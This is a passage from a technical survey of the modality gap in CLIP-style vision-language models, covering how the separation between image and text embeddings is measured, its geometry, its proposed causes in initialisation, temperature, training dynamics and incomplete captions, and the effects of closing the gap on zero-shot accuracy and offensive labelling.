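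With the similarities in the table, a constant shift would give an RMG of 0.40, whereas a matched similarity of 0.33 gives 0.57. Schrodi and colleagues report values between 0.51 and 0.60 on COCO for models trained on the two largest versions of CommonPool. Any value above 0.5 means matched pairs are farther apart than two items of the same kind, so the similarities in these models fall in the same order as the rows in the table.

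Models with nearly the same RMG can have gap vectors of different lengths. A model trained on the smallest, unfiltered version of CommonPool had an RMG of 0.533 and a gap length of 0.733, while one trained on a filtered part of the largest version had an RMG of 0.531 and a gap length of 0.849. RMG has its own weakness because it combines separation with poor matching. If images and captions were scattered through a single region with no relation between them, RMG would be 0.5 even with no gap.

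Another common test is linear separability, which means that a flat boundary can put all the images on one side and all the texts on the other. CLIP's images and texts are linearly separable, but the test doesn't measure how far apart they are, since two compact groups can be perfectly separable and almost touching.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that the distance between means and linear separability both overlook differences in shape between the image and caption embeddings. They measured the distance from each image and caption embedding to its tenth-nearest image embedding. After they shifted the two groups so that their means coincided, which reduced the gap vector to zero, captions were still much farther from their tenth-nearest image embedding than images were.

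Energy distance is also sensitive to shape. It compares the average distance between images and texts with the average distances among images and among texts, and it is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) applied it to several pretrained CLIP models, using 5,000 images with up to five captions each. All of the models had a gap, and how well a model matched images to captions did not explain the size of the gap.

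### A few coordinates account for most of the difference

Most coordinates of an embedding have similar averages for images and texts. Schrodi and colleagues found that a few have very different averages, and that two of these are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found the same for CLIP's ViT-B/32, where a linear classifier using only coordinates 93 and 134 out of 512 distinguished COCO's images from its captions without error. They counted nine coordinates that indicate the modality, judging each by the difference between its image and text means relative to its spread.

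The gap between image and text embeddings is concentrated in a few coordinates partly because of the axes the encoders use. Applying the same rotation to all the embeddings could spread the gap over all 512 coordinates without changing any cosine similarity. The concentration makes the gap easy to find, but the contrastive loss does not depend on it.

The two groups disagree about how much of the gap lies in these coordinates. When Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates that differed most between images and text to zero, one after another, the gap gradually closed. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the gap remains large after the same procedure. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how they measure the gap, because removing coordinates with different means brings the image and text means together without necessarily making the distributions alike.

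### The direction of the gap

Images differ from one another along many directions, and so do texts. The gap vector points almost at right angles to this variation. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, express the condition as

$$\cos(x-\mu_x,\Delta)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(y-\mu_y,\Delta)=0$$

for every image embedding *x* and text embedding *y*. They found cosines close to zero across several models and datasets. Going from a picture of a dog to a picture of soup therefore changes an embedding's position along the gap very little.

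A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. The measurements show that the gap is not a main direction of variation, but some variation along it remains. Chowers and colleagues note that the condition does not hold exactly in real models. When they remove the parts of the gap vector that lie along directions in which texts vary, the remaining vector can be much shorter. The separating coordinates may contribute to this, since Schrodi and colleagues found that those coordinates vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all in the other.

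If every matched image and caption differed by the same vector Δ, the gap would be exactly perpendicular to the variation among captions and among images. When a caption vector *y* and its image vector *y* + Δ both have length one, $y\cdot\Delta=-\|\Delta\|^2/2$, so all captions have the same position along the gap. A perpendicular gap does not imply a constant shift, however, because images and captions can still match poorly in the remaining directions. The low similarity of real pairs suggests that they do.

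### Two off-centre shells

Levi and Gilboa examined CLIP's vectors before the model divides them by their length. The COCO images form a thin shell around their mean, at an average distance of 7.59 with a standard deviation of only 0.44. The captions also form a thin shell. Such shells are typical of data with many dimensions, because the distance combines hundreds of coordinates whose variations largely average out.

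The shells are ellipsoids because a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. They are also tilted relative to the coordinate axes because the coordinates are correlated. Neither ellipsoid is centred on the origin. The length of the mean vector divided by the overall spread is 0.94 for images and 1.03 for texts, so each shell's centre is about as far from the origin as its points are from the centre.

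The similarities that Liang and colleagues measured imply almost the same ratios. An average similarity of 0.47 between images gives √(0.47/0.53), or 0.94, and an average of 0.51 between texts gives √(0.51/0.49), or 1.02. Dividing each vector by its length therefore doesn't remove the offset. The image and text means also point in partly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.31, or an angle of about 72 degrees.

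An embedding's position on its shell affects how similar it is to everything else. Levi and Gilboa call an item's average similarity to all other items of its kind its conformity. Averaging an item's dot products with the others gives the same result as taking its dot product with their average, so conformity depends almost entirely on similarity to the mean vector. On COCO, the correlation between the two was 0.9998. Items with common themes tend to lie closer to the mean direction than items with unusual ones. Part of the similarity between two ordinary kitchen photographs can therefore come from kitchens being a common subject, rather than from what the two photographs share.

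### Different neighbours in each modality

If the two regions had the same internal arrangement, the classes nearest to "beagle" among the image embeddings would also be nearest among the text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by averaging the image embeddings and the text embeddings of each class. For each class, they ranked the other classes by similarity, once with the image averages and once with the text averages. They then calculated the normalised Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0 for identical rankings, about 0.5 for unrelated ones, and 1 for reversed ones.

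| Classes | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three sets of 100 ImageNet classes | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 |

Apart from CLIP on CIFAR-10, the rankings agree no better than random ones would. Taken literally, this means that knowing which classes the image encoder places close together doesn't help predict which class names the text encoder places close together. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Huh and colleagues that even vision and language models trained separately shared more nearest neighbours than expected by chance.

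One possible reason is that the Kendall distance gives every pair of classes equal weight. For a beagle, the order of "teapot" and "lighthouse" counts as much as the order of two other dogs, and most of the 100 classes are about equally unrelated to beagles. Equal weighting could therefore hide agreement about the closest few classes, though it may not be enough to bring the distance all the way to 0.5. The result is good evidence that the two regions are not shifted copies of each other, but it only weakly supports the stronger claim that their arrangements are unrelated.

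### Similarity between two images

Many applications compare two image embeddings directly, for instance to find similar photographs or check whether successive frames of a generated video are consistent. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) argues that CLIP is poorly suited to this because its loss has no term for image-image or text-text pairs. The paper calls this problem intra-modal misalignment.

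The argument starts with one image and two captions that describe it equally well. If both captions have a similarity of 0.33 to the image, each is about 70 degrees away from it. The caption vectors could point in the same direction or be up to 141 degrees apart, so their similarity to each other could be anything from 1 to −0.78. The loss for this image would be the same in either case.

Other images narrow the range considerably. At the optimum derived earlier, two captions written for the same images can differ only in directions that no image embedding uses. The loss therefore never directly controls similarity within a modality, but experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in trained models.

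Mistretta and colleagues replaced one side of an image-image comparison with a text embedding. They gave the text encoder the phrase "a photo of" followed by an artificial word vector, and adjusted this vector until the output was as similar as possible to the embedding of a given photograph. They then used the resulting text embedding to search a collection of images. For searches among texts, they did the reverse, adjusting artificial patches in the image encoder. Both encoders stayed fixed. Across more than fifteen datasets, these searches worked better than comparing images directly with images or texts directly with texts.

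The improvement could have come from the adjustment procedure rather than from comparing across modalities. A control experiment tested this by using the procedure to turn zero-shot classification, which normally compares an image with texts, into a comparison within one modality. Accuracy fell. The advantage of comparing across modalities was also smaller in SLIP, whose training adds a loss for matching two altered copies of the same image.

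Two photographs may have similar image embeddings for reasons unrelated to their subjects. Dhimoïla and colleagues found features that respond only to images, including one kind that responds to badly cropped pictures. Such features could make the embeddings of two badly cropped photographs similar even when the photographs show different things. Text embeddings are less likely to contain this kind of detail.

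### Newer encoders and single networks

The gap also appears in models trained without CLIP's softmax loss. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and four CLIP models, and found features specific to images or to texts in all six. They scored how well the directions of these features distinguish images from texts, which the directions of features that respond to both should not do. SigLIP 2 scored 0.903 and the smaller OpenAI CLIP model scored 0.915, so the separation is about as clear in SigLIP 2 as in the older model.

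Some embedding models from 2025 and 2026 process images and text with one network instead of two encoders. Whether this removes the gap is an open question. The closest evidence comes from *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compared the vectors for image content and caption content inside vision-language models. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, cosine similarity averaged 0.325 between image vectors, 0.101 between caption vectors and 0.020 between image and caption vectors. A linear classifier identified whether a vector came from an image or a caption 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.1 percent when the labels were shuffled.

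Passing images and text through one language model therefore does not by itself mix their vectors. But these vectors represent parts of an input, and the image parts come from a separate image encoder. An embedding model produces one vector for the whole input and is trained directly to make the vectors of matching images and texts similar, so the gap between its image and text vectors could be much smaller.

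## What causes the separation of images and text

Researchers have proposed four main causes of the modality gap: the random initialization of the two encoders, the low temperature, the way gradient descent moves the embeddings, and captions that leave out most of what an image contains. Each explanation relies on the fact that the contrastive loss can be almost zero while images and texts remain far apart.

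### Why the loss tolerates a gap

A toy case shows how this is possible. Let a unit vector $u_i$ describe the content of pair *i*, and let one extra coordinate separate the images from the texts:

$$x_i=(r\,u_i,\;h),\qquad y_i=(r\,u_i,\;-h),\qquad r^2+h^2=1.$$

With *r*² = 0.832 and *h*² = 0.168, the gap vector has length 2*h* = 0.82, as in CLIP. A matched pair has a similarity of *r*² − *h*², or 0.664. Now take one mismatched text whose content vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the image's. Its similarity to the image is 0.5*r*² − *h*², or 0.248. The margin between the two is 0.416, and in general it is

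$$s_{ii}-s_{ij}=r^2\,(1-u_i\cdot u_j).$$

The term *h*² has cancelled, because the gap lowers every image-text similarity by the same amount.

At a temperature of 0.01, the scaled margin is 41.6 and the loss from this mismatched text is about 10⁻¹⁸. Even 32,767 such texts would produce a loss of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Closing the gap would raise the scaled margin to 50, but the loss is already practically zero. At a temperature of 1, the scaled margin is 0.416 and the loss is 0.507. Closing the gap would reduce the loss to 0.474, so gradient descent would tend to close it.

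In the formula, the loss depends on *r*² and the temperature only through their ratio, so a gap of 0.82 has the same effect on the loss as having no gap and a 20 percent higher temperature.

The loss doesn't depend on which side the texts are on, either. If the texts had +*h* as their last coordinate instead of −*h*, every text would coincide with its image, but the margins and the loss would be the same. This also holds when the extra part of each embedding has several coordinates, with a fixed offset *a* for all images and a fixed offset *b* for all texts. The dot product *a · b* is added to every similarity, so it cancels in the margins. The loss therefore depends on the lengths of the offsets but not on the angle between them. There is no obvious reason for two encoders that share no weights to have the same offset direction, and unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly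 perpendicular. The 72-degree angle between CLIP's mean image and text embeddings is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) proves that a gap is unavoidable when every matched pair has a positive similarity and every mismatched pair a negative one. If there are *N* pairs in *d* dimensions, with *N* at least *d* + 2, a flat boundary through the origin has all the images on one side and at least *N* − *d* of the texts on the other. For SigLIP 2, with about 10 billion pairs and 1,000 dimensions, meeting this condition would mean that at most one text in 10 million could be on the same side as the images.

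This result follows from the properties of *p*, the weighted average of the images that is closest to the origin. A text has a negative dot product with every image except its own, so it also has a negative dot product with any average that leaves out its own image. If *p* were the origin, it could be written as an average of at most *d* + 1 images. At least one text's image would be missing from that average, and that text would have a negative dot product with the zero vector, which is impossible. So *p* is not the origin, and because it is the closest average, every image has a positive dot product with it. *p* can also be written as an average of at most *d* images, so the texts of all the other images have a negative dot product with it.

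SigLIP's loss meets the strict condition on the signs if the cut-off between matched and mismatched similarities is closer to zero than the margin on either side of it. But SigLIP learns a bias, which can move the cut-off, and CLIP's softmax has no fixed cut-off. In CLIP, the average mismatched COCO pair has a similarity of about 0.15, so the theorem does not explain CLIP's gap. The theorem also does not determine how far apart the two groups are.

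### Separate cones before training

The offsets, which were given in the toy case, exist in a real model before training starts because of the cone effect. The outputs of a deep network tend to point in similar directions, even when its weights are random. Liang and colleagues found that pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a randomly initialised ResNet, compared with 0.56 in a trained one. They also found cones when they replaced the images with random noise and the texts with random sequences of tokens. An earlier explanation attributed the effect to the uneven frequencies of words in language data, but these results show that it can occur without such data.

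"Mind the Gap" tested what causes the cone effect, the tendency of a network's embeddings to occupy a narrow cone, by feeding random vectors through simple networks with random weights. Networks without an activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, had almost no cone effect. With an activation function, the average cosine similarity between embeddings rose quickly with each layer, reaching 0.99 after two layers with the sigmoid function.

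ReLU shows why. It leaves no negative coordinates, so no two of its output vectors can point in opposite directions. If two input vectors are perpendicular and a wide layer has random weights and no bias, their expected cosine similarity is about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Liang and colleagues proved a more general version for layers with random biases. For two input vectors with a length ratio of ρ, one layer very probably increases the cosine similarity as long as it starts below

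$$\frac{2}{\rho+1/\rho}.$$

For vectors of equal length this limit is 1, so the result covers any two vectors that point in different directions. The probability of an exception is inversely proportional to the layer's width. Transformers and ResNets also have cones, although the proof leaves out some of their components, such as normalisation layers.

The direction of the cone depends on the random weights. Initialising the same network 25 times and running the same data through each copy produced 25 separate groups of outputs. A second theorem explains this by splitting the variance of a network's output into a part due to the data and a part due to the weights. The share due to the weights is at least a constant that reflects the average cosine similarity in the previous layer. In a deep network this constant is close to 1, so the position of an output depends far more on the weights than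 on the input. The outputs of two encoders with different random weights are therefore separated before training, even if both encoders process the same images.

The starting separation between image and text embeddings does not explain why training fails to bring them together. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of the starting position by training two CLIP-style models from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. One started from random weights, with a gap of 1.19. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings as close as possible to the image embeddings, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04. After training, the gap had grown to 1.30 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. All figures are averages over three runs.

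The starting position affects the final size of the gap, but a large gap can form even when training starts without one. The rotation brought the two groups together, but they may still have differed in shape, and the models still had the usual image and text encoders. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap that formed after the rotation came from differences between the groups or encoders, or from the loss.

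### Low temperature and unavoidable errors

Mager and colleagues removed these differences by training two small vision transformers on handwritten digits. Each encoder received its own copy of the same digit, altered by random rotation, cropping and noise. The encoders had the same architecture and starting weights, but their weights could change independently during training. The team trained models at 14 fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 1.

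At a temperature of 0.01, the two groups of embeddings separated almost as soon as training began, and the final distance between their means was 0.75. The final distance fell steadily as the temperature rose, reaching 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, and stayed about the same at higher temperatures. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder had produced an embedding fell from 100 percent at low temperatures to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, at high ones. Neither a difference between images and text nor a difference in starting weights can explain this gap.

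Their explanation is that some errors are unavoidable. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss for image *i* approaches

$$\frac{\max_j s_{ij}-s_{ii}}{\tau}.$$

The loss is close to zero if the matching item has the highest similarity. Otherwise, it is about the gap between the highest similarity and the matching item's similarity, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity gives a loss of about 5. If the encoders cannot correct the ranking, they can still reduce the loss by making all the similarities more alike. Halving every difference would halve the loss from each error, while correctly matched images would still have almost no loss.

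The toy case gives the same result. Suppose an image has two possible captions, again with a cosine of 0.5 between their content vectors, and the training data pair it with the wrong one once in 100 times. Without a gap, each wrong pairing has a loss of 50 at a temperature of 0.01, so the average loss is 0.50. A gap of 0.82 reduces the average to 0.42. The lowest possible average is 0.056, which requires a scaled margin of only log 99, or 4.6. Reaching that average by lengthening the offsets alone would require *r*² = 0.092. At a temperature of 1, the scaled margin cannot exceed 0.5 for these captions, and any gap increases the loss.

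This argument explains why the embeddings occupy narrow regions, but not why images and texts occupy different ones. The encoders could reduce the margins just as well by putting both into one narrow cone, or by moving the content vectors closer together. Mager and colleagues suggest that the denominator of the softmax pushes the two groups apart. But shifting one whole group by the same amount does not change the softmax, so a direct push cannot be the full explanation. The free angle between the offsets may be part of the answer, because once errors make long offsets worthwhile, nothing in the loss keeps the offsets of two independently changing encoders pointing the same way.

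Liang and colleagues found earlier evidence for the roles of errors and temperature. They moved CLIP's embeddings of COCO images and captions towards each other along the gap vector, rescaled them to length one and measured the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. The loss had a second, local minimum after the two groups passed each other. As the temperature rose, this pattern gradually disappeared and closing the gap reduced the loss.

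In a simulation with six artificial image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, closing the gap raised the loss when two of the images were each closer to the other's text than to their own, but not when these two mismatches were removed.

Part of the increase in CLIP's loss may come from the method used to close the gap. In the toy case, moving the groups together and rescaling them raises *r*² from 0.832 to 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 0.01 to about 0.0083, so errors add more to the loss. Moving the groups past each other until they have swapped positions restores the original loss, which would explain the second minimum. In the experiment, closing the gap along this path raised a trained CLIP's loss, but other arrangements without a gap could still have a loss as low as the original.

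Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence because it lets the encoders adapt to the new temperature. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1, and the final gap was smaller at each higher temperature. In a similar experiment by Mager and colleagues, the gap was 0.88 when the temperature started at 0.01 and could change during training, and 0.02 when they gradually raised the temperature to 0.70. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) analyzes training mathematically as continuous movement down the gradient, and also finds that the learned temperature and mismatched pairs influence the gap.

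### Training on identical images and in fewer dimensions

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also removed pairing errors. They trained two image encoders on 2,048 COCO photographs, using the same photograph twice as each matching pair. The encoders had different random weights, but a fixed shift gave their embeddings the same mean at the start of training. When the loss reached zero, the means were only 0.06 apart, yet a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish the two encoders' embeddings on examples it had not been trained on.

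"It's Not a Modality Gap" concluded that the contrastive loss creates the gap and proposed the name "contrastive gap". The paper's result supports this for linear separability, but its gap of 0.06 is far smaller than CLIP's 0.82. Shifting the groups also leaves their shapes and orientations unchanged. Because the encoders started with different weights, the groups may have been separable in some directions as soon as training began to spread them out.

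Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting weights and obtained almost the same distance, 0.058. When they randomly cropped and resized the second copy of the photograph half of the time, the final distance rose to 0.265, although the models matched the uncropped test photographs perfectly in both versions of the experiment. Cropping removes information that the other encoder still receives, so the two encoders can no longer predict each other's input exactly. Because the architecture, starting weights and photographs were the same, this comparison isolates the effect better than any experiment with real captions.

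Fahim and colleagues also found that the gap depends on the number of dimensions. They replaced CLIP's final projections with random projections into smaller spaces, then fine-tuned the model on COCO at a temperature of 0.01.

| Dimensions of the shared space | Distance between means | Accuracy of a linear classifier (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.10 | 78 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 100 |
| 128 | 0.66 | 100 |

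In a separate run with only three dimensions and 1,000 image-caption pairs, the gap closed completely. The image and text embeddings began in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged into rings and then spread over the whole sphere. The team attributes the gap to low uniformity, meaning that embeddings in a large space occupy only a small part of it.

The toy case suggests a related reason. An offset uses up room that the model could otherwise use to distinguish pairs. This loss is large in three dimensions but small in 128, where there are also many more directions in which the two offsets can differ. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of dimension, because each model had to learn its new projections in nine passes through the data at a very low learning rate, and the larger spaces may have needed more time. A low dimension also doesn't guarantee that the gap will close. Chowers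 and colleagues obtained lasting gaps in two and three dimensions when they moved the embeddings directly, without any encoders.

### How gradient descent preserves a starting gap

Chowers and colleagues studied how the gradient acts on two groups that start far apart. Let $Q^x(k,i)$ be the probability that the softmax over texts gives to text *i* for image *k*, and $Q^y(k,i)$ the probability that the softmax over images gives to image *k* for text *i*. Let $w_{ki}$ be the average of these two probabilities. Ignoring a constant factor, one step of gradient descent moves text *i* by

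$$(x_i-y_i)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_{ki}\,(y_i-x_k).$$

The first term pulls the text towards its own image. The sum pushes it away from all the images, most strongly from those to which the model assigns a high probability of matching.

Their first theorem assumes that each group is tight and that the distance between the groups is much larger than their width. Every difference $x_k-y_i$ is then approximately the gap vector Δ, and the step simplifies to

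$$\tfrac12\,(1-S_i)\,\Delta,\qquad S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{N}Q^x(k,i).$$

$S_i$ is text *i*'s probability summed over all the images. A text moves away from the images if its sum is above 1 and towards them if its sum is below 1. Each image's probabilities across the texts add up to 1, so the sums for all *N* texts add up to *N* and average 1. To this approximation, the group of texts as a whole therefore does not move.

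Texts closer to the images get more than their share of probability. With $\mu_y$ as the mean text embedding and the temperature defined as in CLIP,

$$S_i\approx 1+\frac{\Delta\cdot(y_i-\mu_y)}{\tau}.$$

If the gap is 1.19 and the temperature is 0.07, CLIP's initial value, a text that is 0.004 closer to the images than the average text has a total of about 1.07, so it moves away from the images. A text that is 0.004 farther away has a total of about 0.93, so it moves toward them. Training removes the variation along the gap but leaves the gap in place. The approximation is accurate only when the correction to 1 is small, which at a low temperature requires very tight groups.

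The second theorem describes what happens afterwards. It assumes that all the images have the same position *a* along some direction and all the texts have the same position *b*. It also assumes that every total $S_i$, and the corresponding total for every image, equals 1 from then on. The step along this direction is then

$$(a-b)\left(1-\frac{1+S_i}{2}\right)=0,$$

so the distance between the groups along it never changes. In all other directions the images and texts become aligned. The result is the toy case: every matched pair differs by the same vector, which is perpendicular to the variation within each group. This would explain why the gap vector of trained models is nearly perpendicular to the differences among images and among texts.

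Chowers and colleagues tested several of these assumptions. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP's ViT-B/32, the distance between the images and texts was much larger than the spread within either group. In simulations, the totals $S_i$ were uneven at first and approached 1 late in training, as expected once each image and its text are clearly each other's best match. The second theorem does not apply while the totals are uneven.

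The second theorem also leaves out the rescaling of each embedding to length one. On a sphere, a step that spreads the content vectors further apart shortens the offsets, because the total length is fixed. At low temperatures, this shortening becomes negligible once the pairs are matched. At high temperatures, the shortening continues and the gap can close. In the simulations with a temperature of 1 in a formula based on squared distances, which corresponds to 0.5 in CLIP's formula, the gap closed even when it started perpendicular to both groups.

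These simulations also weaken an earlier explanation, dimensional collapse, which holds that a gap arises because the embeddings vary in only a few dimensions. Lasting gaps appeared when the starting groups varied equally in all dimensions. In another test, each group varied along only one direction, with no variation along the gap, yet training removed the gap. The texts in the middle of their group had totals above 1 and moved away from the images more than those at the ends did. This created new variation along the gap, which the second theorem does not allow for.

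### Captions that leave out most of the image

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information imbalance, meaning that an image contains much that its caption does not mention. Unlike the arguments above, this explanation depends on what the captions contain. The image encoder cannot determine from the image alone which details the caption mentions. A photograph of a red car in the rain might have the caption "a red car" or "a rainy street". If both captions appear in one batch, the model has to assign some probability to the one that counts as wrong because it is paired with another image.

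To control the imbalance, they built a dataset of handwritten digits that varied in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption named the digit and all five attributes in random order. Other captions named the digit and only a random subset of the attributes, while the images stayed the same. With one attribute per caption, for example, a small red 6 might be captioned "6-red" or "6-small".

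The team trained small CLIP-style models on each version, with three runs per setting. The gap shrank with each increase in the number of attributes. Nothing else in the data changed, so this is strong evidence that caption content affects the gap. With full captions, training almost closed the gap even though the images and texts had started far apart, which shows that initial separation is not enough to produce a lasting gap.

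In a second experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained three models on Conceptual 12M, the collection of web images. One model saw full captions, one saw a random half of each caption and one saw a random quarter. More complete captions again led to a smaller gap. Cutting up a caption removes information, but it can also leave a fragment such as "of a man with a" that would describe any image poorly, so the effect may be partly due to damaged language.

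Results with filtered training data are consistent with the same explanation. For models trained on the CommonPool web collection with up to 1.28 billion pairs, the gap on COCO was 0.90 without filtering and 0.74 with a filter based on LAION-2B. Filters remove many pairs whose caption has little to do with the image, but they also shrink the dataset and change its subjects, so this comparison isolates the cause less well than the one with digits.

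Schrodi and colleagues give two reasons why missing information should lead to a gap. The first is that the model cannot bring matched pairs any closer, so it reduces the loss by pushing mismatched pairs apart, and every mismatched pair in the loss consists of an image and a text. This argument has the same weakness as the one about the softmax denominator, because pushing all the texts away equally does not reduce the loss.

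Their second reason fits the toy case better. When captions are ambiguous, the best softmax probabilities are less certain. A model can make them less certain by raising the temperature or by lengthening the offset, which reduces the differences between similarities. To test this, they fine-tuned the model trained on full captions on quarter captions, once with a temperature that could change and once with it frozen at about 0.0125. Both versions reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the gap grew considerably more with the frozen temperature. The gap and the temperature can therefore partly replace each other, as the ratio of *r*² to the temperature predicts.

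It is less clear whether ambiguous pairs make a gap the best possible solution. Schrodi and colleagues placed two images and two texts on a circle and searched in steps of six degrees for the arrangement with the lowest loss. The data contained each correct pair twice and each mismatched pair once. The best arrangement they found had a gap, with the images at 0 and 42 degrees and the texts at −84 and 126 degrees.

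But this arrangement is probably not the only one with the lowest loss. Each image appears with its own text twice as often as with the other, so the loss is lowest when the image's scaled similarities to the two texts differ by log 2, or 0.693. This arrangement gives a difference of 0.692 at a temperature of 1. If each image instead coincides with its own text and the two pairs are 72.1 degrees apart, the difference is 0.693 and there is no gap. The closest angle the search could try was 72 degrees, which gives 0.691 and so a very slightly higher loss. The search therefore seems to have chosen an arrangement with a gap because of its step size, rather than because of the mismatched pairs.

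Chowers and colleagues used an even smaller example to argue that information imbalance does not cause the gap. They considered two images with the same caption and concluded that the loss is lowest only when all three embeddings coincide. However, the softmax depends only on the difference between the caption's distances to the two images, so every arrangement with equal distances has the same loss, with or without a gap. As in the toy case, both small examples show that the loss allows a gap but does not require one.

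### Whether images and texts must start apart

The experiments disagree most clearly about whether a gap can form when images and text start out overlapping. Chowers and colleagues explain the gap as left over from images and text starting in two separate groups. In their simulations, a gap that was zero at the start stayed zero at every temperature. But several other experiments produced a gap from an overlapping start. The table lists the gap before and after training for each.

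| Experiment | Matching pairs | How the two groups were made to overlap | Gap at the start | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowers and colleagues | Free vectors, no encoders | Same mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fahim and colleagues | The same photograph twice | Shift | 0 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same photograph twice | Identical weights | 0 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same, with half of the second copies cropped | Identical weights | 0 | 0.27 |
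| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two altered copies of a digit | Identical weights | About 0 | 0.75 |
| Liang and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Photograph and caption | Rotation | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The gap is zero or very small when a perfect match is possible and much larger when the two members of a pair contain different information. The simulations used free vectors, which can match every pair exactly, so they didn't have the unavoidable errors that make long offsets useful, and their result doesn't rule out a gap caused by those errors. We can't tell from the table how much each factor contributes, because the experiments also differ in their networks, number of dimensions and amount of training.

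A gap can therefore form without separated groups. The digits with full captions show that separated groups are also not enough to produce one, at least in a small model that can learn its temperature. This result is harder to reconcile with the second theorem, which predicts that a gap will persist once the theorem's conditions hold. A likely explanation is that those conditions did not hold soon enough. Early in training, the probabilities are uneven, and each change to an encoder's weights moves many embeddings at once, an effect that the simulations with free vectors cannot reproduce.

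Another experiment by Schrodi and colleagues is weak evidence that the loss can close a gap. They drew 1,000 random image vectors and 1,000 text vectors in eight dimensions and optimised them directly. The Relative Modality Gap fell from 0.499 to 0.006. Random vectors like these are spread over the whole sphere, so the two groups overlapped from the beginning, and the starting value near 0.5 reflects only that the pairs were not yet matched. The experiment shows that the loss can match pairs when the two groups already overlap.

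CLIP's training combined all three factors: the starting position, low temperature and incomplete captions. The experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the starting position, since both of its models had the same captions and temperature. The model whose images and text overlapped at the start ended with a gap 57 percent as large as the other model's. That percentage may not hold for CLIP, because these models trained only on COCO, in batches of 64 pairs instead of 32,768, and at a temperature of 0.01 from the beginning, whereas CLIP started at 0.07.

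## What closing the gap changes

Researchers have closed the modality gap either by moving the vectors of a finished model or by changing the training so that the encoders leave a smaller gap. Moving the vectors takes little compute, but it shifts all images together and all texts together, so it cannot correct differences in neighbour order between the two groups. Changing the training can rearrange everything, which makes it harder to tell whether the smaller gap caused a gain or a loss.

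### Subtracting the gap vector

Liang and colleagues tested how the shift they had used to study CLIP's loss affects its accuracy. A shift of strength α along the gap vector Δ turns an image embedding *x* and a text embedding *y* into

$$x'=\frac{x-\alpha\Delta}{\|x-\alpha\Delta\|},\qquad y'=\frac{y+\alpha\Delta}{\|y+\alpha\Delta\|}.$$

At α = 0.5, the two means coincide at their midpoint before rescaling. A negative α widens the gap. These shifts need only the stored embeddings, so no encoder has to run again.

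The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/16, before the shift and at the best gap for each task.

| Task | Original gap | Best gap | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90.1 | 90.8 | Wider |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.6 | 67.4 | Narrower |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1 | 56.5 | Narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9 | 54.0 | Wider |
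| Hateful Memes | 58.0 | 58.1 | Wider |

Three of the five tasks did best with a wider gap. Because each figure is the best result from a range of shifts, the smallest gains may be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues also tested how often CLIP gives people offensive labels. They had CLIP classify 10,954 photographs of faces using 14 descriptions of race and gender, four non-human classes such as "gorilla", and three classes related to crime, such as "thief". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for all seven groups in the data, including from 15.7 to 13.7 percent for white people, from 6.3 to 5.2 percent for Middle Eastern people and from 1.1 to 1.0 percent for Black people. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. But making the gap too small produced more crime-related labels, and making it too large produced more non-human labels.

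### Why a shift favours some classes

A shift changes the answer only if it helps some classes more than others. Let $y_c$ be the text embedding of class *c*. Before the rescaling, the new score of image *x* for this class is

$$(x-\alpha\Delta)\cdot(y_c+\alpha\Delta)=x\cdot y_c-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot y_c+\text{terms that are equal for all classes}.$$

The shift therefore adds $-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot y_c$ to the score of class *c* for every image. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right class and 0.28 to a wrong one, and that $\Delta\cdot y_c$ is −0.34 for the right class and −0.40 for the wrong one. At α = 0.5, the shift adds 0.17 to the right class's score and 0.20 to the wrong one's, so the wrong class now scores higher, 0.48 to 0.47.

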